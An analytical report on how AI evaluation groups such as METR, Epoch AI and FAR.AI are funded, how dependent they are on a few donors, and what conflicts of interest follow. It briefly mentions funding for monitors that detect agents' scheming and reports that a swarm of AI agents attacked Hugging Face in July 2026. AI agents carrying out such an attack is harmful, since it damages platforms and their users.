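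METR stopped taking new bounty submissions on 18 November 2024. It gave no reason in *Pausing the Bounty*, but offered to hire people to write tasks under contract instead. A likely explanation is the staff time needed to help outside contributors and check their work. METR paid the bounties itself, but which donors' money it used is unconfirmed.

### A pooled fund

The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with over $10 million from companies and foundations. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other donors are Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. How much each of them gave is unconfirmed.

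In April 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited researchers to apply for its first round of grants, which supported new methods of testing leading models, including benchmarks. The round funded only research on deployed models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

The AI Safety Fund's second round began in late 2024 with open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of agents, and synthetic content. The fund chose 11 of more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* was published on 11 December 2025. FutureHouse received money for benchmarks of experimental design, and the University of Illinois received money to test the hacking risks of agents that operate computers. Both had already received benchmark grants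 from Open Philanthropy. A project at the company Nemesys Insights combines a benchmark with a study of how much AI helps people.

Pooling spreads the risk among donors. A donor that gave a tenth of the pool would lose about $45,500 if an average project failed. But each donor has less control over which projects are chosen, and all of them depend on whoever runs the fund. The Meridian Institute ran this fund independently until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so an association of AI companies now manages money for research on its members' products.

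### Regranting

Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a group of recommenders helps him choose grants. He and the recommenders enter numerical estimates of how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund calculates the grants from them. An organisation can rank first for its first $100,000 but much lower for its fifth $100,000, so the method tends to spread money across several recipients. The categories in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* add up to about $34.3 million in recommended grants for all causes.

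METR's award in that round was $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching pledges, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Matching money normally arrives only as other donors give, so METR may have received less than the full $548,000. The award went to METR as an organisation, and there is no confirmed award from the fund for a particular benchmark. For 2026 the fund expected to give $20 million to $40 million and to announce its choices in the autumn, according to Granted AI.

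### One grant of $1 million or ten prizes of $100,000

In a made-up example, a donor with $1 million can give it all to one team or offer ten prizes of $100,000. The prizes attract 40 teams, each of which spends $60,000 building a benchmark.

| | One grant | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that do the work | 1 | 40 |
| Total cost of the work | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| Donor's loss if nobody builds a good benchmark | Up to $1 million | Nothing |
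| Loss to teams that do not win | — | $1.8 million across 30 teams |

With a grant, the donor bears the risk, because the researchers are paid even if the project fails. The donor can limit its losses by ending the grant early, and something like this may have happened with Harmony Intelligence's award.

With the prizes, the teams bear the risk. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning $100,000, worth $25,000 on average, but spends $60,000. Entering makes financial sense only for a team that wants to build the benchmark anyway or has outside funding for it. The prize donor then relies on other funders to take the risk. Had Cybench turned out badly, Stanford and Open Philanthropy would have borne the loss, and Schmidt Sciences would have given its $50,000 to another team.

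Prize donors can also waste money by paying for work that would have been done anyway. If eight of the ten winners would have built their benchmarks without the prize, the donor has paid $1 million for two additional benchmarks, or $500,000 each. That could still be cheaper than a grant, but it is hard to tell which winners built their benchmarks because of the prize.

Paying per task limits how much unpaid work a contributor risks at once. A writer whose ten-hour task METR rejected might lose a week or two of work, while a team that loses a competition might lose months. At METR's base rate, $1 million would buy about 333 ten-hour tasks, more than the 228 in METR's enlarged suite. Checking that many tasks would probably be harder than paying for them.

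### Which of these benchmarks people still use

Payment per question produced the clearest success, Humanity's Last Exam. *Nature* published its paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI systems, still listed the exam that year. Without the contest, the exam's makers would have had to find nearly 1,000 specialists some other way. Some tasks from METR's bounties probably remain in the suite it uses to track new models, since a coauthor of its 2025 paper on long tasks mentioned bounties among the costs of that work.

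SafeBench's winners include widely used benchmarks, but the prize had little to do with their creation or adoption. Government institutes and Anthropic were using Cybench before it won, and grants had paid for much of CVE-Bench. The Forum announced the grantees of the AI Safety Fund's second round only in December 2025, and no published benchmark from that round has yet been confirmed.

Paying per question worked for Humanity's Last Exam partly because specialists could write questions independently. TheAgentCompany's tasks all share one simulated company, which would have been hard for strangers to build separately. METR dealt with this difficulty by giving its task writers a standard format, though it still had to test each task. A grant to a single team is more practical for a benchmark with one large shared setting.

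## How much do evaluation groups depend on a few donors?

Epoch AI gets most of its donations from one funder, while METR has a wider group of funders. About nine-tenths of the itemised donations Epoch AI had received by January 2025 came from Open Philanthropy. METR's largest confirmed source supplied a third of its income in 2024. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and tests models, probably falls between them. Open Philanthropy supplied a third or two-thirds of its 2024 income, depending on whether one counts money that FAR.AI passes on to other researchers.

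Prizes and per-task payments cover little of what independent evaluation groups pay in salaries between projects, so losing a donor hurts them quickly.

### Three measures

The simplest measure of donor concentration is the largest donor's share of income. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the donors' shares, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. A group with three donors that give 70%, 20% and 10% of its income scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A group with five equal donors scores 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, and one with a single donor scores 1.

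The index reflects how the rest of a group's income is divided, which the largest donor's share does not. For example, a group that gets half its income from one donor and half from another has an index of 0.50. If the second half instead comes from ten donors who give 5% each, the index is about 0.28, and the group could lose any one of the ten without much trouble.

The third measure is how many months a group could keep working if its largest donor left:

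months = 12 × reserves ÷ (yearly spending − yearly income from the remaining donors)

The table applies all three measures to an invented group that raises and spends $6 million a year and has $3 million in reserve.

| | Donors give 70%, 20% and 10% | Five equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor's share | 70% | 20% |
| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Yearly shortfall if the largest donor leaves | $4.2 million | $1.2 million |
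| Months of work left | 8.6 | 30 |

The best public figure for a group's reserves is usually the net assets on its US tax filing, which are what it owns minus what it owes. Net assets can include unpaid pledges and money restricted to a specific project, so they tend to overstate how many months the reserves would last.

### METR

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. METR's 2024 filing, as summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows income of $13.6 million, almost all from donations, and spending of $8.2 million. Its net assets at the end of the year exactly equalled its $5.4 million surplus, so it must have started 2024 with no net assets.

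METR's largest grant on record is $4,553,935 from the Alignment Research Center, or 33% of its income that year. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* describes the grant as a "program spin-off" and lists it under 2025, while Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* places it in 2024. It looks like a parent organisation handing over a departing programme's money rather than making a donation. Other donors had first given that money to the center. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 to the center from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, and $1.5 million from the Effective Ventures Foundation.

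Impala lists only two other grants to METR in 2024, from Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and neither could have been more than about $184,000. At least $8.7 million of METR's income, or 64%, therefore has no named donor in these records.

Much of METR's funding probably came through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors housed at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities. METR's share was about $17 million, enough for 25 months at its 2024 rate of spending. METR can't have counted all of this as 2024 income, because its donations from everyone but the Alignment Research Center came to only $9 million.

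According to Impala's automated summary, each source supplied less than half of METR's income. If that is right, the largest share was between 33% and 50%, and the index was between 0.11 and 0.39. An index of 0.11 would require the untraced money to come from a great many small donors, which is unlikely if the Audacious Project supplied several million dollars of it.

It is also debatable whether the Audacious Project is one donor or many. Its money comes from many sources, including the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, and few of them are usual funders of AI safety. But METR received the money through a single selection process, and the project supports a new set of grantees every year, so METR cannot count on a second award. It makes more sense to count the project as one donor when judging METR's risk of suddenly losing funding.

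The spin-off grant was also a one-time payment. In the worst case that fits Impala's summary, another source supplied just under half of METR's 2024 income and then also stopped giving. METR would then have had about $2.3 million in annual income against $8.2 million in spending, and its reserve would have lasted about 11 months. Without the spin-off grant, METR would have ended 2024 with about $850,000, or five weeks of spending. Its costs have probably risen since then, as it has been trying to hire.

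METR says its donors now include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had barred METR from its 2023 call for proposals because of Ajeya Cotra's marriage, and Cotra has since joined METR's staff. Whatever the reason Coefficient Giving is not listed, METR is the only large group here that would probably survive if Coefficient Giving stopped all its AI funding.

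### Epoch AI

Epoch AI started in April 2022. Its 2022 impact report gives its funding as $1.96 million, all from one Open Philanthropy grant, for a staff of 13, so it would have scored 1 on the index. At the time, another charity, Rethink Priorities, was its fiscal sponsor, holding its money and handling the legal side. Epoch has since become an independent nonprofit, but Open Philanthropy has remained by far its largest donor.

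The table combines Epoch AI's *Our Funding* with an older version of the same list.

| Date | Sum from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Research on views about the future of AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath |
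| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

By January 2025 Open Philanthropy had given $13.2 million. The other itemised donations were $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah and $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner for a pilot of a new benchmark. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore about 92%, and the index was 0.84. Carl Shulman also gave an unconfirmed amount, and the current list leaves out gifts under $70,000. If other donors had given another $3 million, Open Philanthropy's share would still have been 76%.

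The October 2026 grant is larger than everything Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Other donors would need to have given about $48 million for Coefficient Giving's overall share to be as low as half, and there is no sign that they gave that much.

These are shares of donations. Epoch AI also sells research, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. Epoch AI's clients have included the EU AI Office, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater's AI unit, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Work with our experts*. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* also lists the British research agency ARIA and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The income from this work is unconfirmed. It gives Epoch AI more sources of funding, but Epoch AI tests the models of one of them, OpenAI.

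Donors' shares for a single year are much less reliable. Epoch AI dates the $4.1 million grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025 and gives it a two-year term. Open Philanthropy's awards to Epoch AI in 2025 total $8.6 million using Epoch AI's date, or $12.7 million using Good Ventures' date, which leaves no awards in 2024. Spreading each grant over its term would solve the problem, but the terms of most of the other grants are unconfirmed.

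Without figures for Epoch AI's spending, it is impossible to calculate how many months its funding would last. General support gives it some protection, but only until a large grant runs out. A group that has hired based on $22.7 million would struggle to replace that money from donors who have so far given it a few hundred thousand dollars each.

### FAR.AI

FAR.AI had income of $24.3 million and spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which summarises its tax filing. Donations made up 95.7% of the income. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it that year:

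- $12 million for FAR.AI to give to other researchers (Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*);
- $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach (Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*);
- $1.7 million over three years for shared office space;
- $645,750 for research projects on AI alignment, which Open Philanthropy recommended to pay the expenses of independent researchers.

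These add up to $16.1 million. American nonprofits normally record an unconditional pledge in full in the year the donor makes it, even if it covers several years. On that basis, Open Philanthropy supplied 66% of FAR.AI's 2024 income, and the index was at least 0.44. But the $12 million is not really for FAR.AI's own work. Excluding it from both the grants and the income lowers the share to 34%, close to METR's.

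The regranting also hides the donor from the people who receive the money. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that Open Philanthropy's $12 million funds the programme, whose recipients include Florian Tramèr, who had also led Open Philanthropy's award to ETH Zürich. Anyone counting his group's funders would find both FAR.AI and Open Philanthropy, although the money for both grants came from Open Philanthropy.

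Tax filings have the same weakness. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists 14 bodies that paid FAR.AI a total of $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. The two largest, the National Philanthropic Trust ($14.6 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.8 million), manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays into an account at such a charity and later advises it where to send the money, so the filing lists the charity instead of the donor. Tallinn and Govindaiah gave to Epoch AI this way, and we know their names only because Epoch AI published them.

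The Silicon Valley Community Foundation also pays some of Coefficient Giving's grants. One of its payments to FAR.AI, $625,000 in 2022, matches a general support grant that Longterm Wiki lists for December 2022, and that grant was almost certainly Open Philanthropy's. The index therefore depends on how much of the money one attributes to the same donor.

| Assumption | Largest donor's share | Index |
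|---|---|---|
| Each of the 14 payers is a separate donor | 46% | 0.34 |
| The Silicon Valley foundation and Good Ventures paid only Open Philanthropy's grants | 46% | 0.37 |
| The National Philanthropic Trust did too | 85% | 0.73 |

The second assumption is plausible but too strong, because the Silicon Valley foundation serves many donors. For example, it paid METR in 2024, and METR does not name Open Philanthropy as a donor.

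There is some evidence for the third. Open Philanthropy had recommended at least $23.5 million to FAR.AI by April 2025, counting the grants above, the $625,000, the Inverse Scaling Prize money and $6.65 million for events and outreach in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. The Silicon Valley foundation and Good Ventures together paid only $12.2 million. The other $11.3 million may have gone through the National Philanthropic Trust, or may not have been paid or recorded yet. The true index is probably between those in the second and third rows.

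At least one of the 14 payers may not be a donor. The Players Philanthropy Fund held FAR.AI's money for most of 2022, before FAR.AI became a separate charity. The $786,933 it paid FAR.AI may have been FAR.AI's own money.

FAR.AI had a surplus of $15.7 million in 2024, enough to cover about 22 months of spending. If it had not yet given away any of the $12 million meant for other researchers, only $3.7 million was left for its own work, enough for about five months. It may also have had savings from earlier years.

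In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reported that FAR.AI had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as the main supporters, and described the funding as diversified. Five equal shares would give a concentration index of 0.20, but the announcement did not include the split, so outsiders cannot tell how close to equal the shares are. The funders also overlap, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both paid into the AI Safety Fund.

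$30 million would last FAR.AI three and a half years at its 2024 rate of spending. But it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If its costs doubled too, the money would last about 21 months.

### Groups with fewer public figures

The measures cannot be applied to Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety or SecureBio, because their yearly income and the share each donor gives are unconfirmed. Only some individual grants are known. The AI Safety Fund paid Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to build monitors that detect scheming from an agent's visible behaviour, according to the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $548,000 in general support from Tallinn in the second half of 2023 (Longterm Wiki).

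Donor concentration is easier to measure at Palisade Research, a smaller nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. It received $1.7 million from seven funders in 2024, including $726,000 from Founders Pledge, $300,000 from the Good Forever Foundation and $200,000 from the National Philanthropic Trust, according to Grantable's *Palisade Research*. Its largest donor gave about 43% of the total, and its index was about 0.25 however the remainder was split among the other four. So a small group can have a fairly broad donor base, although the original donors behind the donor-advised fund are again unknown.

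### Donors in common

One donor's decision could hurt several groups at once, a risk that is missed when each group's dependence is measured separately. The table marks the funders that METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI have named or that appear in their tax records. A dash means a link is unconfirmed.

| Source of money | METR | Epoch AI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | — | Yes | Yes |
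| Jaan Tallinn, directly or through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | — | Yes |
| Founders Pledge | Yes | — | Yes |
| David and Lucile Packard Foundation | Yes | — | Yes |
| European Union contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Tallinn and the EU appear in all three columns. Tallinn's confirmed gifts are small next to the groups' budgets, so losing his support would be only a minor problem for each. Coefficient Giving supports two of the three groups but gives them much more. If it stopped, Epoch AI would lose most of its donations and FAR.AI possibly more than half, and both would be applying to the same few remaining funders at the same time.

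### The Forecasting Fund

In 2026, Coefficient Giving withdrew from one subject, AI systems that make forecasts or help people reason soundly. It had invited proposals for such systems and benchmarks of them, and planned to give about $8 million to $10 million. A typical grant would have been $100,000 to $1 million, so the call could have funded roughly 8 to 100 projects.

Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. It gave no reason in the notice. It is unconfirmed how many projects it went on to fund, whether the fund stopped or renewed any existing grants, and what earlier grantees did afterwards. One of those grantees was FutureSearch, a company that Open Philanthropy had given $356,000 to automate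 the writing of forecasting questions.

Applicants had therefore written proposals for a fund that announced its closure 19 days after their deadline. They lost time but had not yet lost income. The risk is greater for an organisation that depends on the fund for its running costs, because replacing a large grant is slow. If a new donor took the four to six and a half months that Coefficient Giving usually takes with an American university, the invented group with 8.6 months of reserves would have two to four and a half months to spare. That assumes the group applied on the day it lost its donor and the first new donor it asked said yes. A group with five weeks of reserves would have to start dismissing staff before a new grant arrived.

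Builders of forecasting benchmarks were also the least likely to find other funding within Coefficient Giving. Its forecasting call had been open to tests of forecasting accuracy that clearly improved on existing ones such as ForecastBench, and to tests of how useful AI forecasts are to people making decisions. Such proposals would now have to go to a broader call and compete with work on preventing catastrophes.

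Coefficient Giving withdrew from one subject, not from AI measurement as a whole, and eight months later it made its largest grant to Epoch AI. This makes donor shares harder to interpret. A group with grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds has one donor, but it would still have the other fund's support if one closed. A group that gets all its money from one fund is more exposed than its donor share suggests.

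### New money in 2026

Most of the traceable new money in 2026 came from an existing donor. Coefficient Giving's three grants to Epoch AI that year total $26.1 million, more than half of everything it has given the group since 2022. The grants greatly increased Epoch AI's funding but almost certainly did not reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving.

Governments are the most promising source of broader funding. METR has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and says this provides a small part of its income. FAR.AI leads a consortium advising the European Commission on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, and is a subcontractor on a second project about harmful manipulation. The value of both contracts is unconfirmed.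 Contracts also pay for specified work, so they are less useful to a group than the same amount of general support.

Some smaller donors fund work that evaluation groups share. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a network of about 400 members that has built a standard format for recording test results so that researchers can compare scores from different laboratories. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million for biosecurity research in September 2026, but that money went to a university.

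AI companies and their employees are the obvious remaining source of funding. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. FAR.AI does paid work for developers but limits income from them to 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The limit would have been about $2.4 million on its 2024 income.

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from individuals. Elizabeth Barnes, one of METR's leaders, wrote in quick takes on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, a condition that also appears on its donation page. The date of the change is unconfirmed. The new policy excludes a group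 of well-paid potential donors who know METR's work, at a time when, as Barnes wrote, pay at those companies is making it harder for METR to recruit.

No grant from the OpenAI Foundation to any of these groups is confirmed.

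## Can an evaluator be independent of whoever pays it?

The usual case for paying evaluators with foundation money runs like this:

- AI developers gain from mild results, so their money threatens an evaluator's judgement.
- Foundations do not sell AI, so their money carries no such threat.
- Foundation money therefore protects an evaluator's independence.

The claim about developers is mostly right, although developers sometimes want high scores, and they can influence evaluators without paying them. The claim about foundations is weaker, because some of their staff and donors have close ties to AI companies. Epoch AI is a clear counterexample to the conclusion. About nine-tenths of its itemised donations by January 2025 had come from Open Philanthropy, but it had still let OpenAI pay for its best-known benchmark.

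### What OpenAI paid for

A high score on a capability benchmark is good advertising for a developer, while a low score on a risk benchmark may spare it expensive safeguards. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is a capability benchmark, so OpenAI stood to benefit from a high score.

Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

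Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for its presentation of o3 on 20 December. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in its paper about seven hours before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%. Epoch AI still did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

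These terms became public in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the organisation conceded that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

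There is no sign that Epoch AI chose problems or graded answers to suit OpenAI. The harm was that outsiders could not check the o3 score, because OpenAI had run the test itself and had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on a holdout set (problems that testers keep back from developers), according to The Decoder. Epoch AI was then finishing a 50-problem holdout set, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

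A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only large distortions. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose answers its developer has. If the answers gave the model no advantage and the two sets are equally hard, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50 holdout problems. By the usual 95% standard, Epoch AI could conclude that the first score was inflated only if the model solved about seven or fewer. An advantage of five percentage points would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI could also, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve the holdout problems.

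Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access to contributors and the public from the start of any future project. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned harder problems. Disclosure is an improvement, since readers can now discount OpenAI's scores, but OpenAI still owns the problems.

### Fees, access and permission to publish

Some evaluators charge the companies they test. Google paid outside groups for the time they spent testing the February 2024 version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, according to a report quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. The groups designed their own methods and worked from one day a week to full time.

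Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it defends this as the way to build an evaluation industry like older, established ones. It refuses fees that depend on its findings, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it.

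These rules prevent a developer from buying a verdict outright, but Apollo Research may still want the next contract. A rough measure of the pressure is:

expected cost of a harsh report = yearly fee × (chance of renewal after a mild report − chance of renewal after a harsh one)

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year and would renew the contract with 90% probability after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one. The harsh report costs the evaluator $150,000 on average. That is 15% of income for a group that earns $1 million a year, but 1.5% for one that earns $10 million. An evaluator can therefore reduce the pressure to write mild reports by having many clients, or by signing a contract for several years so that one report cannot end it.

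METR avoids this pressure by taking no money from AI companies, but it still needs access to their models. Elizabeth Barnes has listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and several companies provide it even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. If a company withdrew free access, METR could still pay to use its released models but not its unreleased ones, so a company can end METR's pre-deployment testing of its models by declining to take part.

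Companies can also control what an evaluator may publish. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR's staff described the tests as informal pilots and said METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Refusing money did not solve either problem. METR says it now aims to disclose in its reports on companies any conflict it cannot remove.

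### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, paid at $10 million a year, to the AI developer OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed a broader partnership instead. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from the research it funded.

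When Open Philanthropy made the grant, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were advising it on technical questions and living in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published its reasons for the grant, and OpenAI's staff reviewed that explanation before publication.

This grant is weak evidence of bias in the later benchmark grants, because it was a gift and its three-year term ended well before the 2023 call. Open Philanthropy's links with Anthropic matter more. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first major funding round, of $124 million. That investment gave him a financial interest in selling AI, though the current size and ownership of his stake are unconfirmed.

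Karnofsky also connected Anthropic to METR. A 2024 copy of METR's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as an unpaid adviser while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. METR was testing Anthropic's models in that period without taking the company's money. The list of dangerous abilities in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also drew on Karnofsky's work, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges in a footnote. None of this shows that he favoured Anthropic, but it does show that an evaluator can have a personal link to a developer without a financial one.

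Foundations may also favour alarming results. A funder that supports evaluations because it fears a catastrophe may be more willing to renew the grant of a group whose tests keep finding dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy hoped in 2023 that low scores would reassure worried experts, which suggests it saw this risk. Its concern about catastrophe could bias it towards alarming results and its ties to Anthropic towards reassuring ones, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

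### Ajeya Cotra and METR

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as ARC Evals. Cotra, who led the 2023 call, was married to him. Open Philanthropy disclosed this in a footnote to the call, and Cotra wrote separately that ARC Evals could not apply because of the marriage.

The exclusion kept METR from receiving Open Philanthropy's money, but METR still influenced the call. Christiano and Barnes both commented on a draft. Open Philanthropy named METR's tasks as an example of eligible work and recommended that applicants use METR's standard format for writing tasks, which would let METR easily run grantees' benchmarks alongside its own. Before the launch, Cotra had also asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether the call would do more harm than good. The 17 respondents who let her name them included Christiano and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

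Recommending METR's format was still reasonable, because the UK's AI Safety Institute was using it and few other organisations had experience of building such tasks. Open Philanthropy would probably have made a worse call if it had excluded METR's staff from the discussion as well as the grants. But readers had to trust Cotra's judgement on a subject where her husband had an interest, which is a good reason for printing the footnote.

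Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to its AI strategy in 2025. At least one other employee made a similar move. According to an early 2025 copy of METR's *Rebecca Baron*, Baron, then on METR's operations staff, had worked on grant logistics and compliance at Open Philanthropy.

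When grant officers move to organisations they have funded, critics can reasonably ask whether they were generous to a future employer. That concern does not fit Cotra well, because Open Philanthropy had barred METR from her own call and METR does not list Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Still, the moves show that the field is small enough that people who choose which tests to fund may later work with the people who build them. A grant officer who hopes to do so has a mild reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

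### Coefficient Giving's safeguards

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to list the relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. Coefficient Giving's lawyers then choose a remedy for each conflict. They may disclose it to the other people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant.

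Coefficient Giving also bars staff from trading shares of companies on a restricted list and discourages them from joining grantees' boards. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would be harder to justify under this policy than it was in 2017.

The policy covers team members but does not mention the donors' own investments, although a donor's stake in a developer could be worth far more than any employee's. Outsiders also cannot see the lists or the remedies. Open Philanthropy published staff relationships by default until August 2017 and has since handled them internally, so the 2023 footnote went further than its normal practice required.

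Open Philanthropy's older *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* gives the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The links with Anthropic are less direct, because Anthropic makes the models that grantees test and is not itself the grantee. Staff would presumably have to disclose such a link too, but a reviewer who looks only for ties between the investigator and the applicant could miss it.

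### Donations from Anthropic's staff

The ties may soon become financial. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that this will produce about $370 billion in new charitable assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. If donors gave away a tenth of the assets each year, one-twentieth of that would be $1.85 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give in total in 2026.

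Coefficient Giving has been preparing for donors of this kind. Its funds are open to people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares AI evaluators to a research institute that depends on a drug company for money and has to judge its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute gradually loses its ability to say that a drug does not work. On this view, groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic are already less able to call for limits on the company, however well it behaves. TNW similarly argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations".

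Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient Giving does not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith reports that the fortune of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna has so far supplied most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so the critics are mainly describing a future risk. There is no confirmed case of Coefficient Giving punishing a grantee for its findings about Anthropic, but such pressure would be hard to detect, since a cautious evaluator may avoid a subject without being asked.

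In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood Research had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Smith. If Anthropic's staff become large donors to Coefficient Giving, OpenAI could dismiss a harsh report from a group it funds as biased in favour of a rival. A mild report on Anthropic would also invite complaints of favouritism.

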